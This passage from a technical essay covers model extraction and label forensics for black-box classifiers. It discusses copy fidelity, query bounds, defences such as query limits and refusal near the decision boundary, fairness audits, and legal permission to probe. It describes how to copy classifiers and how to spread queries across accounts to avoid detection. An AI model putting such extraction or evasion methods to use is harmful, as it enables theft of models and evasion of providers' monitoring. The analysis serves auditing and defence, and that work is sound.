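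This difference is only a tendency. An extractor made a copy with 82.5% fidelity from a thousand ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, most of them presumably far from the boundary. Label forensics also needs some inputs that are less typical when it has to choose between two rival descriptions, as in the contrast test for "spam" and "contains a link", because those inputs must fit one description but not the other. Active learning applies the same principle to extraction by querying inputs that plausible copies would label differently. Typical inputs are therefore most useful for suggesting a description, which an auditor can then test on inputs that distinguish it from its rivals.

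### A copy has the same unnamed labels

A perfect copy of the target classifier returns "LABEL_1" whenever the target does, so its owner still has to find out what "LABEL_1" means. Any experiment that uses only hard labels would give the same result on the copy as on the target. The copy makes these experiments easier to run, because its owner can submit millions of inputs without paying for them, reaching a query limit, or alerting the provider.

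An extracted copy also provides more than labels. UNBOX, which describes image classes, needs confidence scores, and J-Miner, which builds rules for text classifiers, needs internal activations. An investigator with only label access to the target could run either on a copy. Jagielski and colleagues mention that the owner of a functionally equivalent copy could also check whether the copy's internal calculations reveal attributes of the input unrelated to the task. However, if a copy was trained on labels, its scores and activations come from its own training and may differ from the target's even where the labels agree.

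The labels are also less reliable on unusual inputs. Jagielski and colleagues queried a classifier of clothing pictures, then trained several models on its answers, with different random choices each time. The models agreed on 93.4% of ordinary test images, 67.1% of adversarial examples and 60.2% of images made of random pixels. Among the ordinary images, agreement was easiest on those most typical of their class.

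Searching on a copy could mislead an investigator, because the search begins with inputs from many domains. Most are irrelevant to the target, and the copy's labels for them may be accidents of its training. It would make sense to use the copy to find candidate descriptions and then test the best ones on the target, since testing takes few queries (200 for the contrast test).

The investigator also may not be able to confirm that a copy is perfect. Jagielski and colleagues show that deciding whether two networks always agree is NP-hard, even with access to both sets of weights. No known method solves NP-hard problems efficiently in every case.

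### Copying with an inferred data domain

Copies trained on data from outside the target's domain do much worse, as *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) notes in its review of earlier work. If label forensics can identify the domain, it should therefore help an extractor choose better images. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2023 by copying a CIFAR-10 classifier with images from several sources, including corpus search. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with images generated from Domain Bridge's descriptions.

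Both papers report accuracy, not fidelity, but the accuracies limit what the fidelity can be. If the copy's accuracy is a and the target's is t on the same test images, then

a + t − 1 ≤ fidelity ≤ 1 − |a − t|

The target was 94.9% accurate. The last column of the table gives the resulting range, assuming all the accuracies were measured on the same test images.

| Source of the training images | Number | Labels from | Copy's accuracy | Possible fidelity |
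|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Flowers | 5,000 | Target | 34.4% | 29.3–39.5% |
| ImageNet, chosen at random | 5,000 | Target | 35.5% | 30.4–40.6% |
| Caltech101, a collection of common objects | 5,000 | Target | 45.5% | 40.4–50.6% |
| ImageNet, chosen by corpus search | 5,000 | Target | 72.0% | 66.9–77.1% |
| Unused CIFAR-10 training images | 5,000 | Target | 81.3% | 76.2–86.4% |
| Generated from inferred descriptions | 5,000 | Target | 84.8% | 79.7–89.9% |
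| Generated from inferred descriptions | 50,000 | Descriptions | 95.2% | 90.1–99.7% |

Accuracy varied widely between classes. The Caltech101 copy recognized 77.1% of cats but 0.1% of automobiles and 0.3% of horses. With corpus search, the figures were 74.4% for cats, 92.9% for automobiles and 57.8% for horses. The search also worked better when it accounted for how closely the categories were related. Average accuracy was 63.0% when images were chosen only by how consistently they received the label.

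Images can be useful for training a copy even when they lead to a wrong description of the label. In the 2024 paper, corpus search described the "truck" class as "entertainment center", yet the 2023 copy classified 79.8% of trucks correctly. If both results come from the same selection of images, the mismatch behind the wrong description had little effect on the copy's accuracy. This is plausible, because an image of furniture that the target labels "truck" still shows how the target responds to large rectangular objects.

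The comparison favors corpus search because it counts the 5,000 images but not the queries used to find them. The search takes at least 50,000 queries, and an extractor could keep all those answers as training data. A fairer test would give every method the same total number of queries. The experiments show that well-chosen images help when the training set is small, but they do not show that a domain search finds such images with the fewest queries.

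#### Training without the target's labels

For the last row of the table, the team trained a new model on 50,000 generated images, each labeled with the class whose description had produced it. The target had helped to find the descriptions but did not label these images. The new model's 95.2% accuracy cannot be compared directly with the 84.8% above it because the new model had ten times as many training images, so the difference does not show that the target's labels made the other copy worse.

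The 95.2% is also surprisingly high, because in *Attackers Can Do Better* a copy trained on generated images did much worse on real CIFAR-10 photographs than on other generated images. Zhang and colleagues write that their model's accuracy exceeds "the target model's accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set", so it is not entirely clear whether they tested their own model on the real photographs or on generated ones. The result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

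Even if the figure is right, the model might not share the target's mistakes. The target mislabels 5.1% of the test images, and a description such as "car" doesn't show which cars it mislabels as trucks. This may not matter to someone who needs a good classifier of vehicles and animals, but an attacker looking for the target's mistakes would still have to query the target.

Jagielski and colleagues did measure agreement, so their experiment gives a better idea of how closely someone can copy a model knowing only what its labels mean. Their target was an ImageNet classifier trained on a billion Instagram photographs. They trained one model on ImageNet's own labels, which anyone who knows the meaning of the classes could use, and another on the target's scores for the same images. They measured fidelity, or agreement with the target, leniently, using the five most likely classes. With about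 130,000 images, the first model's fidelity was 85.0% and the second's was 86.4%. With all 1.3 million, they reached 95.1% and 96.2%.

Knowing the classes and having suitable images was therefore enough to produce nearly all of the agreement. This result probably understates how much the target's answers add, because the lenient measure doesn't count many disagreements about the most likely class.

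#### A repeated column

The 2024 paper gives a much lower accuracy for corpus search than the table above. It reports an average accuracy of 35.5% for a "corpus-based" copy, which it describes as trained on a sample of the images that corpus search selected. However, the 2023 paper reports 72.0% for a copy trained on such images, and 35.5% for one trained on images chosen at random from ImageNet.

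The two 35.5% columns are identical for all ten classes, including 35.8% for airplanes and 23.2% for trucks. Separate training runs would almost never match to a tenth of a percentage point in every class, so the 2024 paper most likely reprinted the wrong column. The relevant earlier result is 72.0%, so generated images still do better, but by 12.8 percentage points instead of 49.3.

### Ten bits or thirty million

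Choosing one of 1,000 equally likely concepts takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Since a ten-class answer carries at most 3.32 bits, three answers could in principle be enough. The CIFAR-10 network that Carlini and colleagues studied has 935,370 parameters. If each were an independent 32-bit number, together they would contain

935,370 × 32 ≈ 29.9 million bits

and determining them would take at least 9 million ten-class answers.

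Both figures are idealized. Real weights are not independent or spread evenly over all 32-bit values, so fewer bits may describe them. An attacker may also accept less precision, and at 18 bits per parameter the minimum falls to about 5.1 million answers. The freedom to rescale neurons saves only one number per hidden neuron, or 832 in all, which is less than 0.1% of the total.

Actual attacks need far more queries than the minimum. The same formula gives a minimum of about 130,000 answers for the 13,546-parameter networks that Ito and colleagues recovered, but their attack used 5.3 billion queries for each, around 40,000 times as many. Jagielski and colleagues describe a worst case in which a small network responds to only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. With 256 levels per pixel, extracting a network with two layers, each 30 neurons wide, could take on the order of 256¹⁰ (about 10²⁴)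 queries, even for an attacker who sees raw outputs. An investigator trying to find the complete meaning of a label would have the same difficulty if the rule behind it responded to so few inputs.

The 10-bit figure applies only if the list of concepts is complete and every query is perfectly informative. Corpus search also involves choosing among 1,000 categories, but it needs far more than three answers because individual images are unreliable evidence. Measuring the sampling radius of two sentences can take about 1,000 queries, the same number used to produce the CIFAR-10 copy with 82.5% fidelity.

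An approximate copy can therefore take fewer queries than a description, despite the large difference in theory. The answers used to make that copy contained at most 3,322 bits, but the extractor already had much of the other information it needed from suitable photographs and a network trained on ImageNet. An investigator who doesn't know the domain has to use queries to identify it.

### Defences that also hinder auditors

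Strict query limits can hinder an auditor more than they hinder a well-prepared thief. In the earlier loan example, measuring the gap in approval rates to within 3 percentage points took 3,160 queries. With a limit of 1,000, the margin of error grows to 5.3 points, more than half of the 10-point gap. A thief with the right photographs could still make the 82.5% copy.

An auditor who samples real loan applications sends inputs that look ordinary individually, but the total number may still attract attention from whoever monitors the model. Gaikwad recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic attributed about 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to three competing laboratories. The exchanges were spread over some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account. If an auditor sent 3,160 queries from one account, that would be nearly five times the average.

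Label forensics looks more suspicious to a monitor than model extraction does. The investigator submits sentences on unrelated subjects, then dozens of slight variations on a few of them. A system that looks for unusual subjects or near-identical queries could flag both steps. Spreading the queries over many accounts would make them harder to detect, but an honest auditor may not want to copy an attacker's methods.

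The earlier defences that Diao and colleagues list include giving wrong answers to inputs outside the expected domain. This would especially harm label forensics, because an investigator who doesn't know the domain will start with many such inputs. The investigator's search could then end with a description of the false answers. An auditor using real applications would mostly be unaffected.

Altering a few labels at random would barely change a measured gap. If 1% of answers flipped, a 10-point gap would appear as 9.8 points on average. But random changes would weaken the test in which an auditor changes only the applicant's sex and sees whether the decision changes. If each answer had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 20 of 1,000 such pairs would show a difference even for a classifier that ignored sex, so a single changed decision would no longer prove that the classifier used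 it.

#### Refusing to answer

Gaikwad studies classifiers that can refuse to answer some queries, for example by sending them to a person for review. Suppose the fraud filter refuses 30% of ordinary traffic. It can choose these queries at random or refuse those closest to the threshold. Refusing the closest ones makes it harder for a fraudster who knows the threshold to find a transaction that just passes. But it also helps someone trying to copy the filter, because each refusal is a sign that the query is near the threshold.

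Let d be the classifier family's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility, and ε the share of inputs on which the copy may be wrong. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the number of queries in the worst case grows as

d/ε with random refusals

d · log(1/ε) with refusals near the boundary

For an error of 1%, 1/ε is 100 and its natural logarithm is about 4.6, so refusing borderline queries could reduce the number of queries needed to copy the model by a factor of roughly 20. This advantage disappears for simpler problems, such as linear classifiers with well-behaved data, where an extractor can find the boundary efficiently from labels alone.

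Refusals near the boundary would do little harm to label forensics, since typical inputs still get answers. They could make a fairness audit inconclusive, though. Suppose a lender's classifier gives these answers for 1,000 applicants from each group:

| | Approved | Refused | Sent for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 300 | 600 | 100 |
| Group B | 200 | 500 | 300 |

Among applicants who got a decision, 33.3% of group A and 28.6% of group B were approved, a gap of under 5 points. Depending on the reviews, the final gap could range from 20 points in favour of group A to 20 points in favour of group B. To measure it, the auditor would need the reviewers' decisions as well as the classifier's.

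#### Defences that leave the labels alone

Hiding the scores does not hinder a fairness auditor, and methods that identify a copy afterwards can also be harmless. In *CITED*, Shen, Seraj and colleagues (2026) protect classifiers of graphs, without changing anything for honest users, by recording the target's answers to a few inputs near its decision boundary and checking whether a suspect model gives the same answers. This method relies on extractors having queried near the boundary. It would probably be weaker against a model trained only on inferred descriptions of the labels, because that model's boundary may differ from the target's.

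### Permission to probe

Whether a query is allowed can depend on who sends it. Services' terms of use often ban reverse engineering, or training a competing model on the answers. The ban on training competing models is aimed at extraction. The ban on reverse engineering can also cover label forensics, depending on its wording, because an investigator is trying to work out something the provider has not disclosed. Zhao and colleagues describe the legal and ethical side of extraction as underexplored.

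Trade secret law is more permissive than many contracts. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, a person may lawfully discover a secret by observing, studying or testing a product that is available to the public, unless a valid legal duty restricts them. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act, also from 2016, does not count reverse engineering as an "improper means" of acquiring a secret. Neither law determines whether someone has broken a contract, so an investigator who accepted a service's terms could still breach them.

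Regulators have stronger rights. The EU's Digital Services Act lets them require very large online platforms to explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms, and lets approved researchers request platform data. The EU's AI Act lets authorities see the documentation and training data of high-risk systems and, under stricter conditions, their source code. An official with these powers may not need label forensics. The powers are much less help to an independent researcher who finds an undocumented classifier from a small developer. If the model is public, the researcher can download it and query it locally, though its license may set conditions.

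In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for independent researchers who test generative AI systems in good faith. Companies would promise not to take legal action against them or suspend their accounts for it. A version for classifiers would also need a rule on whether researchers may train copies of the classifier, since a copy made for an audit could be just as useful to a competitor as a stolen one.
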